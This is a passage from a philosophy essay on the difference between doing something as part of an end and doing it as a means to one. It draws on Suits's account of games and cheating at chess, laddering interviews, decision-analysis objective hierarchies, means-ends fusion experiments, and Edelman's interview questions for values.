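The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt had made a more general argument of this kind in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, an essay from 1992 (Frankfurt, 2009). He starts from the familiar view that a means gets its value from a desirable end outside itself. In his view, final ends are also useful, because people need them to have anything meaningful to do. In a note that Schmidtz quotes, he imagines a person who could do a great deal of good merely by pressing a button. He thinks a life devoted to this good, with nothing to do but press the button, would be less meaningful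 than one devoted to a smaller good that required complex and varied activity.

She should still press the button if doing so would cure malaria, and then find something else to do. Frankfurt is comparing how meaningful the two lives are for the people who live them, not how much good they do.

Wanting an end for the sake of the work raises a difficulty. A doctor who loves difficult cases still has to want her patients to recover. If she treated them slowly to make the work last, she would no longer be practising the medicine she loved. She can avoid the difficulty because her patients' recovery matters apart from her love of the work. It is harder to see what someone is doing when she works for an end that doesn't matter, such as getting a small ball into a hole in the ground.

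### Why nobody can win at chess by cheating

Suits (1967), in *What Is a Game?*, pointed out that a sensible person who only wanted a ball in a hole would carry it there, not hit it with a stick from several hundred yards away. He developed the idea in *The Grasshopper* (1978), and Reiland, in *Squid games and the lusory attitude*, sets out the book's definition of playing a game in three parts. A player tries to achieve a specific state of affairs. She uses only means that the rules permit, and the rules exclude more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones. She accepts the rules just because they make the activity possible.

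Suits distinguished three ends in chess. The first is an arrangement of the pieces in which the opponent's king is under attack and cannot escape. The second is winning, which means reaching that arrangement by legal moves. The third is playing, the activity of trying to win. He noted that a person can pursue some of these ends without the others.

| End | Can someone reach it by cheating? | Can the loser reach it? |
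|---|---|---|
| The arrangement of pieces | Yes | No |
| Winning | No | No |
| Playing | No | Yes |

Suppose Anna is playing Ben in the final of a club chess tournament. She would have checkmate if her rook were at the other end of the board, but one of her own pawns is in the way. While Ben gets a coffee, she lifts the rook over the pawn. He comes back, sees that his king is trapped and shakes her hand, and the club gives her the trophy.

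Anna has the arrangement of pieces and the trophy, but she hasn't won. A cat walking across the board could have produced the same arrangement, and nobody would say it had beaten Ben. But a win is inconceivable without legal moves, because winning consists of reaching checkmate by making them. By Moore's test, then, playing by the rules is part of winning.

A particular legal move is easier to replace. If Anna could have given checkmate with either her queen or her bishop, each move would have been a way of winning. Whichever move she chose would have served her in two ways, by putting the piece where it needed to be and by being part of her win.

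If Ben finds out that Anna cheated, he will tell the club that she didn't win, and he will be right, even though people do say that someone "won by cheating" and her name may stay on the trophy for years. Suits's claim that nobody can win while breaking a rule is a little too strong. When a tournament official catches a first illegal move, the players normally correct the position, the opponent gets extra time, and the offender may go on to win. That win still consists of legal moves, because the illegal one no longer counts.

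Hickson (2022) objects to a different part of the theory in *Illusory checkmates*. Suits's definition requires a goal that can be identified before play, and Hickson argues that chess has none. The objection has some force, since a king is "under attack" only because of the rules for moving the pieces. But it doesn't affect the difference between Anna's position and a win, because anyone who knows the rules can recognize the position from a photograph that doesn't show how the pieces got there.

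Whether the rules matter to Anna in this way depends on what she wants. If she wants only the trophy, obeying the rules is one way to get it, and lifting the rook is another. Suits makes the same point about poker. Someone who cheats to take the pot has changed his end from winning the game to gaining money.

A player who still wants to *win* can't make that change. In *The Rules of the Game*, an excerpt from *The Grasshopper*, Suits describes two retired generals, Ivan and Abdul, who break every rule they can get away with. In their last chess match, Ivan rearranges the pieces to put Abdul in checkmate and cries "I've won!" Abdul sweeps everything except his own king to the floor and says the king is free to move. Ivan then tries glue. By then neither can win at chess, because neither is playing it.

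A rule can also be part of the end in activities other than games. Suits imagines seeing a colleague about to be murdered. He could shoot the murderer, but he is committed to a rule against killing, so he tries to take the weapon away and arrives too late. He wanted to save his colleague without killing anybody, so shooting the murderer would not have achieved his end. Suits denies that this was a game, because the rescuer obeyed the rule for a moral reason and not just to make an activity possible. Similarly, telling the truth may be part of the friendship an honest friend wants, but she doesn't do it to make friendship more challenging.

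### Playing for the struggle

Suits's account leaves open why anyone would want to win. In *Games and the Art of Agency*, Nguyen (2019) distinguishes two kinds of player. An achievement player wants to win, either for its own sake or for something that winning brings, such as money. A striving player takes on the end of winning because she wants the struggle. She chooses an end for the sake of the means, which reverses the usual order.

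Nguyen used to play racquetball with his wife for their health and enjoyment, and he tried hard to beat her. He thinks that if a professional had offered free lessons to him alone, he could reasonably have refused them, because he would have started winning easily and spoiled the games. Someone who mainly wanted to win should have taken the lessons. So Nguyen must have wanted to win only during the game, and only because trying to win made the game good.

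Playing by the rules is part of winning, but *trying* to win is also part of playing. A striving player tries to win for that reason. The struggle includes trying to win but not winning, since a player who loses a close game has struggled as much as her opponent. So someone can need to have an end, and to pursue it seriously, without needing to achieve it.

A chess player also has to forget, while she plays, why she adopted winning as an end. Nguyen describes a friend's ten-year-old son who so enjoyed winning at Monopoly that he kept lending his father, who was losing, money to prolong the game. If the chess player cared about the struggle in that way during a game, she would avoid good moves so as not to win too soon, and she would never feel that she was fighting for anything.

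An argument by the philosopher Elijah Millgram seems to show that this is impossible. He imagines a car salesman who would sell more cars if he really wanted moonroofs, and who takes a pill that makes him want one. When the salesman loses his job, he is offered a discount on a car with all the extras. Millgram thinks he won't pay for the moonroof, because he will remember that he took the pill only to be a better salesman, and concludes that the desire was never real. The same reasoning would count against striving players, and perhaps against Kate, who also took on an end because it would be good to have one.

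Nguyen replies that the salesman needed only to have the desire, whereas a striving player needs to act on it. She can't have the struggle unless she tries to win, so her reason for wanting to win is also a reason to try to win. This seems a good reply, and it helps Schmidtz too. Kate wanted goals to pursue, and merely feeling enthusiastic about surgery would not have given her a career.

Nguyen imagines suggesting charades to a party of awkward guests. If the game makes them anxious and quarrelsome, they can stop, and winning immediately seems pointless. He therefore calls winning a *disposable* end. Kate can't dispose of her devotion to her husband in the same way. During play, winning is something like a final end, but it fails the test because it doesn't outlast the further end it serves.

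Some philosophers would say that a striving player is only pretending to want to win. Camp (2023), in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, thinks that this view can describe nearly all the same facts as Nguyen's and is simpler, but she agrees with him that the wish to win is real. She doubts that players shut out the rest of their lives as thoroughly as he suggests. In her experience, even skilled and absorbed players often notice how the others are feeling and choose their moves partly with that in mind. Some who set out to enjoy the struggle find that they have started to care about the result.

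Camp's picture fits most family games better. It also means that a player may not know exactly why she wants to win, or that her reason may be different after an hour. Nguyen says that in the middle of a game he can explain a move by saying it will help him win, and explain why he wants to win by saying he plays for fun. On Camp's account, the second explanation might no longer be true when he gives it.

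## Interviews that ask why something matters, and experiments on merged means and ends

Market researchers, decision analysts and psychologists ask people why they value things, mostly with some version of "why is that important to you?" The reply can name either an effect of the thing or a whole that it belongs to. The reply may also be out of date. A chess player asked in the middle of a game why she wants to win may give the reason she had an hour earlier.

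### What a ladder records

*Laddering* is an interview technique in which the interviewer asks why something matters, then why the answer matters, and so on. It goes back to Dennis Hinkle's 1965 psychology dissertation. According to the *Laddering* entry in The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology, Hinkle thought that the meaning of a personal construct lies in what it implies and what implies it. A personal construct is a distinction, such as honest or dishonest, that someone uses to make sense of the world. Implication can link a part to its whole as well as a cause to its effect. Someone who says that being honest implies being a good friend may mean that honesty leads to friendship or that it is part of friendship.

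Reynolds and Gutman (1988), in *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation*, gave consumer researchers a step-by-step version of the interview and tied it to a narrower theory, in which a product's attributes are means, the buyer's personal values are ends, and the consequences of using the product connect the two. The interviewer asks how several brands differ, picks a difference that matters to the respondent, and keeps asking why it is important.

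In a study of salty snacks, one woman said that the strong taste of flavoured chips made her eat less, so she didn't get fat, so she had a better figure, which gave her self-esteem. Most of these steps are causal, but not getting fat is probably most of what she means by a better figure, rather than a cause of it. The ladder, a diagram of her chain of answers, joins those two with the same line as all the others.

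Another respondent drank wine coolers, a light alcoholic drink, when he got home from work. They filled him up, so he stopped sooner than he would have with beer, stayed awake, and could talk to his wife once the children were in bed. Reynolds and Gutman put "good family life" at the top of his ladder. Staying awake only makes the conversation possible, but the conversation itself is plausibly part of their family life, much as the talks in the kitchen were for Ruth, the pharmacist. He said that talking keeps the relationship going, which could mean that talking is part of good family life or that it helps bring it about, and the interviewer didn't ask which he meant.

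The analysis then removes any clues the conversation held. Researchers give each kind of answer a code and count how often one code "leads to" another, meaning that it comes earlier in somebody's ladder. In the worked example, which uses hypothetical data from 67 people, "carbonation" leads to "thirst-quenching" four times directly and six times with other answers in between. The researchers then map the links that occur often enough, usually at least three to five times in a sample of 50 or 60. A line on the map means only that people mentioned one thing and then the other, so although a ladder can contain the relation of part to whole, nobody can tell from the map where it does.

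Some parts disappear even earlier, when the researchers choose their codes. Reynolds and Gutman combined "not too drunk", "not too tired" and "don't say dumb things" into a single code, "avoid negatives of alcohol", because separate codes would have collected too few links to appear on the map. Each of these answers is one way of avoiding the negatives of alcohol, so combining them removed the relation between the specific answers and the general one before the counting started.

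The method also discourages answers that would show something is valued as part of an end. Reynolds and Gutman warn that people may dodge a sensitive question by "waffling", which they explain as redefining the question at an equal or lower level. People do this. But suppose an interviewer asked Ruth why a good family life mattered to her, and she described Sundays with her father and her daughter turning up in the kitchen at ten o'clock. She would be spelling out what she wanted, which Wiggins regarded as a large part of deliberation, but an interviewer trying to climb the ladder might take it for evasion.

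Final ends can get lost too. When asked why a satisfying drink after work was important to him, the man with the wine coolers replied, "Because it is. I just enjoy it." A philosopher asking "why?" would normally stop there. Reynolds and Gutman treat the reply as a block, and the interviewer gets round it by asking what he would drink if he had no coolers. The resulting ladder contains his wife and his family life but not his enjoyment. This is reasonable for a drinks company, which wants to know why he buys the cooler, since he would presumably enjoy a light beer as well. But as an account of what he values, the ladder is incomplete, because he plainly said he enjoyed the drink.

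The question about having no coolers is close to a useful test because it asks the respondent to imagine something removed, as Moore did to tell parts from causes. The interviewer would only have to ask the man instead whether anything would be missing if he and his wife never talked in the evening but stayed just as fond of each other.

### Keeney's two structures

Decision analysts, who help people and organisations choose between options, found a clearer way to separate parts from causes. Ralph Keeney argued in *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992) that people should work out their values before they look at the alternatives, because alternatives are only the means to achieve them. He uses "means" broadly here. If Ruth is choosing between lunch and a walk with her father, either would be a way of spending time with him rather than a step towards it.

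Keeney tests objectives by asking why each one is important. Often the answer is that it affects something else, which makes it a means objective. If it is one of the things the decision is ultimately about, it is a fundamental objective. A summary of *Value-Focused Thinking* describes a further kind of answer, in which one objective specifies another. For example, someone may say that reducing child casualties in car accidents is important because reducing human casualties in car accidents is important.

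Suppose a town has 400 casualties a year in car accidents, 60 of them children. The mayor wants more people to wear seat belts, fewer child casualties, and fewer casualties overall. If we ask her why seat belts matter, she will say that she wants fewer casualties. If we ask why child casualties matter, she may give the same answer. But child casualties are part of the total by definition, so preventing ten of them lowers the total by ten. If a thousand more people wear seat belts, the town has to wait to see how many injuries that prevents, and it may find that a type of seat belt doesn't work.

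Keeney therefore puts the seat belts in a means-ends network, which shows how some objectives affect others and helps the mayor predict what each option would do. He puts the casualties in a separate hierarchy of fundamental objectives, with all casualties at the top and those among children and adults underneath.

The separation matters when she compares options. JPT's *Asset Management*, an article for petroleum engineers, applies Keeney's approach to a pipeline. Fewer operating accidents would mean fewer deaths, less environmental damage and less time out of service. The operator should compare its options by deaths and damage and leave out the number of accidents, since including it would count the same harm twice. For the same reason, the mayor should leave seat-belt use out of her final comparison.

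The mayor would also count children twice if she listed child casualties next to the total. In that case, though, the remedy is to list child and adult casualties and add them to get the total. Unlike a means objective, which drops out of the evaluation, a part stays in and supplies the measurements. The mayor may think that an injury to a child is worse than an injury to an adult, and she can act on that only if child casualties are listed separately.

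*Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) lists four questions that the decision analysts Clemen and Reilly suggest for building these structures. They fit together like this:

| | Moving up | Moving down |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | Why is that important? | How can this objective be achieved? |
| Parts and wholes | Of what more general objective is this an aspect? | What do you mean by that? |

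Laddering uses only the top left-hand question, but the bottom left-hand one would help with the two women who both say they are honest because they want good friendships. If an interviewer asks them what more general objective honesty is an aspect of, the woman who would mind an undetected lie can say "being a good friend". The woman who has only noticed that liars lose their friends should say that honesty isn't an aspect of friendship, only a way to keep friends. In practice she might not understand the question that precisely, and the interviewer would have to explain what he meant by an aspect.

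Road casualties are also an unusually easy case because they can be added together. Nobody can work out the worth of a friendship by adding up the worth of its honesty, its patience and the time spent together, and if Moore was right about organic wholes, the friendship's worth may not equal any such sum. An interviewer can use the hierarchy to record that this woman sees honesty as part of friendship, but would need another method to find out how much a friendship without honesty would be worth to her.

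### Hens and their living space

Engineers face the same problem when they turn a value into something they can build. In *Translating values into design requirements* (2013), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a *values hierarchy*, with values at the top, general norms below them, and specific design requirements at the bottom. His main example is how people turned animal welfare into requirements for chicken housing such as battery cages. According to the blog summary *Chapter 20 Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2023), designers move down the hierarchy by *specifying* a value or norm in more concrete terms, and people pursue each lower item *for the sake of* a higher one.

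"For the sake of" is as broad here as it was in Aristotle, who applied it to both bridle-making and riding. Suppose a norm says that hens should be able to move about, and the matching requirement sets a minimum floor area for each hen. Moving about is plausibly part of a hen's welfare, whereas the floor area is not part of it but is necessary for moving about. A requirement to ventilate the shed would also be for the sake of welfare, but mainly because stale air makes hens ill.

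Specification sounds more like the relation between a whole and its parts, and Wiggins and Richardson used the word for working out what an end amounts to. But a designer who specifies a norm as a number of square centimetres has moved from what welfare consists in to what will secure it, and she needs facts about hens to choose the number. Someone could build a values hierarchy correctly without marking where that change happens.

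### Fifty-five goals

People seldom give a single kind of reason when they explain their goals freely. In *What Makes Goals Choiceworthy?*, Fowers, Cohen and colleagues (2019) interviewed 11 people working for Teach for America, a programme that places paid volunteers in under-resourced American schools for two years. Each person listed five important goals and spent 90 minutes explaining why they had chosen each one. The researchers interviewed them again four months later.

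The researchers sorted the reasons into three groups. *Hedonic* reasons concerned a specific outcome, such as an income, a qualification or a feeling. *Eudaimonic* reasons concerned a way of living, such as being a good person or doing meaningful work. *Structural* reasons concerned how a goal fitted with other goals, often as a step towards one of them. Of the 55 goals, 28 had reasons of all three kinds, 19 had two kinds and 8 had one.

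So at least 28 of the goals served or fitted other goals and were also, for the same person, part of a worthwhile way to live. An interviewer who crossed off every goal that someone linked to another goal would have discarded more than half the list, including these 28.

The study also shows how easily coding can miss the relation between part and whole. Some people wanted a graduate degree simply as an achievement, and one said that she wanted another degree under her belt. Others saw graduate study as part of becoming an educated person. Fowers and colleagues coded the second answer as both hedonic and eudaimonic, which fits what these people said about the value of graduate study. But the answer also relates one goal to another, and the scheme puts such relations under structural reasons. The main codes for a goal that serves another goal are "means to another goal" and "enhances long-term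 goal", and neither describes study that is part of being educated.

Fowers and his co-authors chose these 11 people because they expected them to have thought hard about their goals, so the proportions may not hold for other people. Even among these 11, some noticed only during the interview that their priorities had changed, and one man realised that his list left out getting over a break-up, although it was among the most important things to him.

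### Activities that merge with their goals

Other psychologists have studied experimentally something that seems very similar to a constitutive means. Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018), in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, proposed that people do an activity for its own sake when they perceive it as fused with its goal, which they call *means-ends fusion*. Association is central to this theory, as it is to Mill's account of how money becomes part of a miser's happiness. Woolley and Fishbach (2023), in *The Means–Ends Fusion Model of Intrinsic Motivation*, list four things that strengthen the fusion: a unique link between the activity and the goal, frequent past pairing of the two, similarity between them, and a short delay between the activity and the goal.

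*The structure of intrinsic motivation* (Fishbach and Woolley, 2022) reviews experiments on the fusion of means and ends, which researchers usually measure by its effects. They ask people how interesting or enjoyable an activity is, or whether it feels more like fun or like work, or they tell participants that the session is over and see who carries on.

The timing of a reward affects intrinsic motivation. In one experiment, people considered either what they gained while watching the news on a late-night show or what they would gain afterwards, such as something to talk about. The first group were more intrinsically motivated to watch. In another, participants were paid to read an extract from a book. Those who expected their payment at once enjoyed the extract more than those who expected a bonus in a month, and they were more likely to go on reading in their free time.

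Giving people an extra reason for an activity can weaken the bond between the activity and its end. In a 1973 experiment, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett promised children who liked drawing a "Good Player Award" with a gold star and a red ribbon. After receiving the awards, the children drew much less. In a later study, three-to-five-year-olds ate less of a food after hearing that it would help them to read or count. These findings are a concern for laddering interviews, because the interviewer keeps prompting people to think of further benefits. But in the experiments someone else supplied the extra reason, and the effect might differ when people think of it themselves.

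Enjoyment also predicts whether people persist. One January, Fishbach and Woolley asked people how much they enjoyed pursuing their New Year's resolutions and how important the resolutions were. Two months later, people who had reported more enjoyment were more likely to have persisted, but the importance they had reported did not significantly predict persistence.

### Merging without being a part

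An activity can merge with a goal in a person's experience without being part of the goal. Fishbach and Woolley suggest that people become addicted to opioids when they can no longer separate the medicine from feeling well. The painkiller is still an instrumental means for the addict, because her relief depends on what the drug does to her body, but she now experiences taking it differently.

Several of the experiments produce fusion between things that are obviously cause and effect. In Melnikoff and colleagues' computer game, people clicked on tiles to win a bonus, and the more strongly clicking was associated with the bonus, the more engrossing they found the game. But a more reliable link to the bonus doesn't make clicking part of receiving money. In a high-school maths class, Fishbach and Woolley gave students snacks and coloured pens while the teacher played popular music, and the students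 attempted more problems than students in an ordinary lesson. They may well have experienced the lesson as fun, but eating snacks isn't part of solving equations.

A constitutive means can also be only weakly fused with its end. Fishbach and Woolley observe that walking to work benefits health, the environment and the walker's bank balance, and that having so many benefits weakens the mental link between walking and exercise. People may therefore prefer to drive to work and then use a treadmill. Yet the walk is exercise in the same sense as Schmidtz's two-mile run, whether or not it feels that way. Someone who hates running and goes only for the exercise also has a constitutive means with hardly any fusion.

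The theory is about motivation, so this mismatch isn't a fault in it. Fishbach and Woolley say that the content of the activity and of its goal does not matter, so in principle any activity could merge with any goal. Similarity makes fusion easier but isn't required. Schwartz and Wrzesniewski (2019), in *Reconceptualizing Intrinsic Motivation*, complain that social scientists have long treated the relation between means and ends as essentially arbitrary. The relation between a part and its whole can't be arbitrary. A person might come to enjoy lying to her friends so much that she lies for its own sake, but her enjoyment could not make lying a part of honest friendship.

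Researchers' definitions also mix different relations. The more recent study *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time Culture and Goal Domains* counts an activity as intrinsically motivated when people can't separate its benefits from it "mentally or temporally". Wiggins's cloak meets the temporal condition, although it is only a cause of warmth. The workplace study *The impact of enterprise digital transformation on employees' intrinsic motivation* describes fusion as the degree to which an activity helps people achieve their goals, a description that also fits taking an effective painkiller. The original theory contributes to this, because Kruglanski and colleagues predict that people who experience fusion will see the activity as more *instrumental* to the goal.

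### Whether people can report it

People can say whether they enjoyed something or would like to go on, so they can report part of what the theory describes. Asking them why works less well. Fishbach and Woolley think that someone who strolls for its own sake would not know how to answer, or would say that she strolls in order to stroll. In a laddering interview, her silence would look like a block. An interviewer might get a fuller answer by asking what makes a stroll a good one.

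People are also poor at predicting how an activity will feel. When Fishbach and Woolley offered online workers extra payment for their next task, the workers expected to enjoy it less, apparently because they assumed that a task with a bonus must be dull. They actually enjoyed it more. In another experiment, the tasks were rating photos of cute animals for 30 cents a minute and counting letters in words for 40 cents a minute. About half of those given a choice took the counting, but people assigned to the photos kept going longer and earned more.

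Reynolds and Gutman had already found that consumers were not particularly good at recognising which rung of their own ladders their brand preferences depended on. They compared how people ranked brands with how the same people had rated those brands on each rung. They concluded that researchers should be suspicious of surveys in which people rate their own reasons.

These mistakes all concern feelings and preferences, so they don't show that people would misjudge what is part of a goal. The woman who thinks an undetected lie would spoil a friendship is saying what she counts as a good friendship, not predicting how she will feel. She may know what she counts as good even if she can't tell whether she would enjoy the next conversation with her friend. None of the experiments here asked participants to judge whether an activity was part of its goal or a cause of it, so they are no evidence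 either way.

*Constitutive and instrumental goal orientations* (2010), an earlier study by Fowers and two colleagues, came closer to the question. The researchers distinguished goals whose means and ends are separable from those whose means and ends are inherently related, and expected the second kind to go with eudaimonic well-being. But they were predicting which people flourish, and they assumed they could tell the two kinds of goal apart.

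Fowers has since used the distinction to criticize Kruglanski himself. Kruglanski and a different group of co-authors had described love as one means that can result in significance, the sense that one matters. In *Are merit and appreciation instrumental aims?*, Fowers (2026) replies that love helps to constitute significance and that a means-end account misdescribes it. He also thinks the evidence for their hypotheses is thin. The same problem with means-end description arises in *When People Serve as Means to Goals*, whose thesis is that couples are satisfied when each partner feels instrumental to the other's important goals. Helping one another is surely part of a good marriage, but if a husband drives his wife to an exam, calling him instrumental to her goal doesn't distinguish what he has done for her from what a taxi driver would have done.

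To settle this, researchers would have to ask questions like the one about the undetected lie. Measuring the couple's happiness would not be enough, because love could make people feel significant under either account. Researchers could ask people to imagine getting the same sense of mattering from another source, such as fame, and then ask whether they would have everything they wanted from being loved.

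## Edelman's interview questions for constitutive judgements

In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (2021), a short draft, Joe Edelman outlined an interview that asks people to imagine getting the benefits of something without the thing itself. Edelman, a philosopher and entrepreneur who had designed measures of meaning for technology companies, wanted an alternative to *revealed preference*, the practice in economics of treating what people choose as evidence of what is good for them. He thought this practice misleading, since someone may buy a car only because she can't get to work without one. He meant the interview to show which questions would identify a person's values, and he did not propose running it on the scale economists would need.

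### What people attend to

Edelman's interviewer starts with what a person pays attention to when she makes a choice. Edelman's example is making a witty remark to colleagues. He thinks choosing this remark over his second-best one reveals less about him than his earlier decision to look for witty things to say. He calls the result of that decision an *attentional policy*, something a person regularly attends to when choosing in a given kind of situation. In a draft from two months earlier, Edelman (2021) compares it to a policy of phoning one's mother on Sundays, because in both cases the person doesn't weigh the costs and benefits each time.

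"Be honest" is too vague to be an attentional policy because it doesn't tell people what to attend to. One honest person may notice what she feels about each topic and let it show, while another may watch for false impressions her words could leave and correct them. People have to choose between policies because nobody can attend to everything at once.

An interviewer can check whether someone has the policy she claims. If she says she tries to be vulnerable with people, she should remember some recent chances to be vulnerable, including a few she didn't take. She should also know when the policy doesn't apply. Edelman, for example, doesn't want to be vulnerable when giving a stranger directions. But someone who speaks carefully only because she fears her boss would also pass this check, so Edelman needs further questions to find out which policies are values.

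### The driver, the employee and the friend

Edelman compares three cases. A driver watches the road because she doesn't want to crash. An employee chooses his words carefully because his boss fires people who speak imprecisely. A third person has decided to be more honest with his friends and recently told one about something he was struggling with. Since then the friendship has felt closer and stronger, he has found it easier to think what to say, and the friend has been unexpectedly helpful.

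All three people have noticed benefits. According to Edelman, the driver and the employee make an *instrumental judgement*, which rests on expected costs and benefits. The honest friend makes a *constitutive judgement*, treating the benefits as evidence that honesty is a part of good relationships. Someone making such a judgement asks whether one thing is impossible without another, is somehow lesser without it, or gains a kind of wholeness by having it.

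Edelman thinks constitutive judgements save effort. Once the friend has decided that honesty belongs in his friendships, he needn't list all its benefits or work out in every conversation whether it will do any good. He will reconsider only if he starts to think he got the overall pattern wrong.

However, only one of the benefits bears directly on whether honesty is part of a good friendship. The other man's helpfulness shows only that honesty is useful, just as arriving safely shows that watching the road is useful. The closeness is the relevant benefit, because telling someone about a struggle is plausibly part of being close to him. The honest friend can see this only because he already has some idea of what closeness is.

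Edelman also describes a constitutive judgement as "a part-whole claim, or a claim to synergy", but the two aren't equivalent. Synergy is causal. Maize and beans often grow well together because the maize gives the beans something to climb and the beans enrich the soil, but the beans aren't part of the maize. Someone could likewise discover that honesty and trust help each other without concluding that either is part of a good friendship.

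### Monday and Tuesday

*Two Things Oft Called Values*, a draft for Edelman's online textbook, Values-Based Data Science & Design, is the earliest version of his ideas and explains much about his questions. In it, he imagines that he hasn't been honest with a friend and feels terrible about it. On Monday he tells the friend the truth, to clear the air and feel better, and notices many benefits he hadn't expected. By Tuesday he has decided to be honest in all his relationships, for no single reason, and finds it hard to imagine a good life without honesty among friends.

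Edelman prefers to say that his honesty had a focused purpose on Monday and "diffuse, untracked benefits" on Tuesday, when he was no longer watching for any particular result. He prefers this to calling honesty an instrumental value on Monday and an intrinsic one on Tuesday, because he doubts that anyone can systematically separate instrumental from intrinsic values.

In June 2021 Edelman drew the difference as two shapes. The employee's reasons form a chain, in which careless speech annoys the boss, who fires him. The honest friend's reasons form a star, because they point in many directions and don't depend on one another. Edelman adds that the friend expects to discover more benefits and would stay honest if any one of them turned out to be a mistake.

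Edelman was already calling this kind of honesty part of the good life, but its many benefits are still effects. In the August draft, he said that people adopt such policies by making judgements about parts and wholes, and he kept much the same signs for recognising these policies. The signs therefore fit a policy with many benefits that nobody is tracking, but it is an open question whether they also fit a part of a whole.

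### The interviewer's questions

The interviewer in the August draft asks about four things, in this order. The table shows the answers Edelman would expect.

| Question | Driver watching the road | Honest friend |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this wise to attend to? | To avoid a crash | Many unconnected reasons, with more still turning up |
| What if the benefits no longer depended on it? | She would attend to something else | He would still be honest |
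| Would you let a clone do it for you? | Gladly | No |
| Where is your attention while you do it? | Partly on whether she is safe | Wholly on being honest |

Edelman reports that these signs almost always agree. He gives no figures, and the appendix planned for a sample interview contains only the words "to be done". He also admits that the questions require a lot of introspection and that the answers are much harder to verify than purchase records.

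### Many reasons or one

Money is a problem for the question about reasons. Suppose a freelance translator always looks first at what a job pays. If we ask her why, she mentions the rent, the dentist, a loan to her sister and the freedom to turn down rude clients, and she could list more. Her reasons form a star, and she would still look at the pay if her rent were free, even though the money is only a means to these things.

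Edelman could answer that the translator's reasons all pass through one result, having money, and so form a chain with a star at the end. But the honest friend's reasons may pass through one result too. Perhaps honesty produces trust, which brings the help and the easy conversation. The shape depends on how finely the interviewer divides the reasons. Edelman's next question works better for the translator's case, because she would stop looking at the pay if the money came anyway.

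A person can also have a single reason for doing something even when the activity is part of the end it serves. An amateur cellist spends an hour every morning listening for exactly the tone he wants, and his one reason is that he wants to live as a musician. That reason is as focused as wanting to keep a job, but because he never performs, the hour is a large part of living as a musician. If he were preparing for an audition, he could also give one reason, but his practice would be a cause of passing.

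One of Edelman's own examples raises the same difficulty. Janet believes in taking responsibility for her family, and she takes a job she hates because she sees no other way to feed her children. Edelman says that her choice expressed her values if she was looking for ways to take responsibility, but mostly reflected a tough situation if she was desperately looking for any job that would feed the family. He is right that the job is only a means. But feeding one's children is surely part of taking responsibility for them, so Janet's urgent aim of feeding hers may belong to the value that Edelman contrasts it with.

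People may also misreport their reasons. In the notes to his June draft, *Values, Preferences, & Meaning* (Values-Based Data Science & Design), Edelman describes a man who claims to think about global ecosystems while taking out the rubbish. The man says he does this for diffuse benefits, but he really wants his ecological friends to like him. Edelman would ask whether he would still do it if he were sure that they liked him.

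### If the benefits came anyway

The August draft has two versions of this question, and they are not equivalent. In the first, the policy no longer works. The driver imagines that she will crash whether or not she watches the road, and the employee imagines that his speech doesn't affect whether he keeps his job. In the second, the policy would still work but is no longer needed, because the honest friend imagines that he could magically get the same benefits without opening up.

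Edelman applies the first version to himself in a story about hiring. He used to choose colleagues for their brilliance, effectiveness and sense of play. Then he noticed that he and one colleague were excited about contributing to the same long-term trends, and he began to look for this first. His teams now seem more likely to stay together, and they have new kinds of conversation. He says he would still hire this way if he knew it would have neither effect. This is good evidence that he cares about more than them, but it doesn't settle whether he thinks shared purpose is part of a good team or simply likes it.

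The first version reverses Moore's test for parts, because it keeps the means and removes the end. If a woman values honesty only as part of her friendships, she may say she would drop it if it had nothing to do with them. An interviewer would then put her honesty in the same class as watching the road. The version with magic comes closer to Moore's test, because it keeps the end and removes the means.

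However, that version misclassifies Schmidtz's run when the runner hates running. If he were offered the exercise without the run, he would accept, so Edelman's interviewer would conclude that his judgement about running was instrumental. The interviewer would be right that he doesn't value running, but wrong about how the run serves him.

### Imagining the impossible

The honest friend couldn't get all the benefits of honesty by magic. He can imagine someone helping him without knowing about his struggle, and conversation flowing without it. But if telling each other such things is part of being close, nobody could be close without doing it.

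Edelman's magic could give the honest friend the *feeling* of closeness. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as making a friend, while they floated in a tank. He thought we would not plug in for life, partly because we want to do things and not just experience doing them. So the honest friend may be picturing only the feeling when he accepts the magic, and the friendship itself when he refuses it.

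Philosophers call a "what if" that supposes something impossible a *counterpossible*. Kocurek's survey, *Counterpossibles*, explains that standard theories make all counterpossibles empty, and *The Counterpossibles of Science* gives the reasoning. To judge a "what if", we look at the possible situations most like our own in which the supposition is true, and ask what else is true there. If there are no such situations, the statement counts as true whatever it goes on to say. So if closeness without honesty is impossible, "If I had closeness without honesty, I would miss nothing" and "If I had closeness without honesty, I would miss something" are both true on this view.

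Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, defend the common-sense view that some counterpossibles are true and others false. Timothy Williamson thinks all of them are true. A stock example is Thomas Hobbes's attempt to square the circle, which is impossible. It seems true that the mathematicians of his day would have been surprised if he had succeeded, and false that sick children in distant mountains would have been thrilled. According to *Against Vacuism*, we suppose something contrary to fact by giving up some of our background assumptions, and we can suppose something impossible in the same way.

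If so, the interviewer should find out which assumption the honest friend gave up. He may have stopped assuming that closeness requires openness, and so imagined something other than closeness while still calling it that. Or he may have taken "the same benefits" to mean only the help and the easy conversation. In either case, his claim that he would miss nothing is poor evidence that he thinks of honesty as merely a cause.

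The friend's objections to the question are more useful. The interviewer wants to know how he thinks of honesty, and she can learn that without settling whether counterpossibles can be false. If she asked a pianist whether she would like to have played a sonata without playing its first measure, the pianist might reply, "Then I wouldn't have played it." The reply shows that the pianist regards the measure as part of the sonata, but not whether she is fond of the measure. Similarly, if the friend says "but then we wouldn't be close", he has stated a constitutive judgement, but hasn't said whether he values honesty anywhere else.

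The interviewer also has to rule out a failure of imagination. A woman who has found only one painkiller that works may say that she can't imagine relief without it, but she will understand when the interviewer describes a new drug. No description of closeness without shared troubles should satisfy the friend, because he will think that two people who hide their troubles from each other aren't close.

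The question about the undetected lie avoids the problem because such lies are possible. But a woman who says that the lie would spoil something may just disapprove of lying in general, so the interviewer should also ask about a lie to a stranger.

### Handing it to a clone

Edelman's question about the clone resembles another of Nozick's imagined machines, the *result machine*, which produces in the world any result that its user would have brought about. Nozick found it most disturbing that his machines would live our lives for us.

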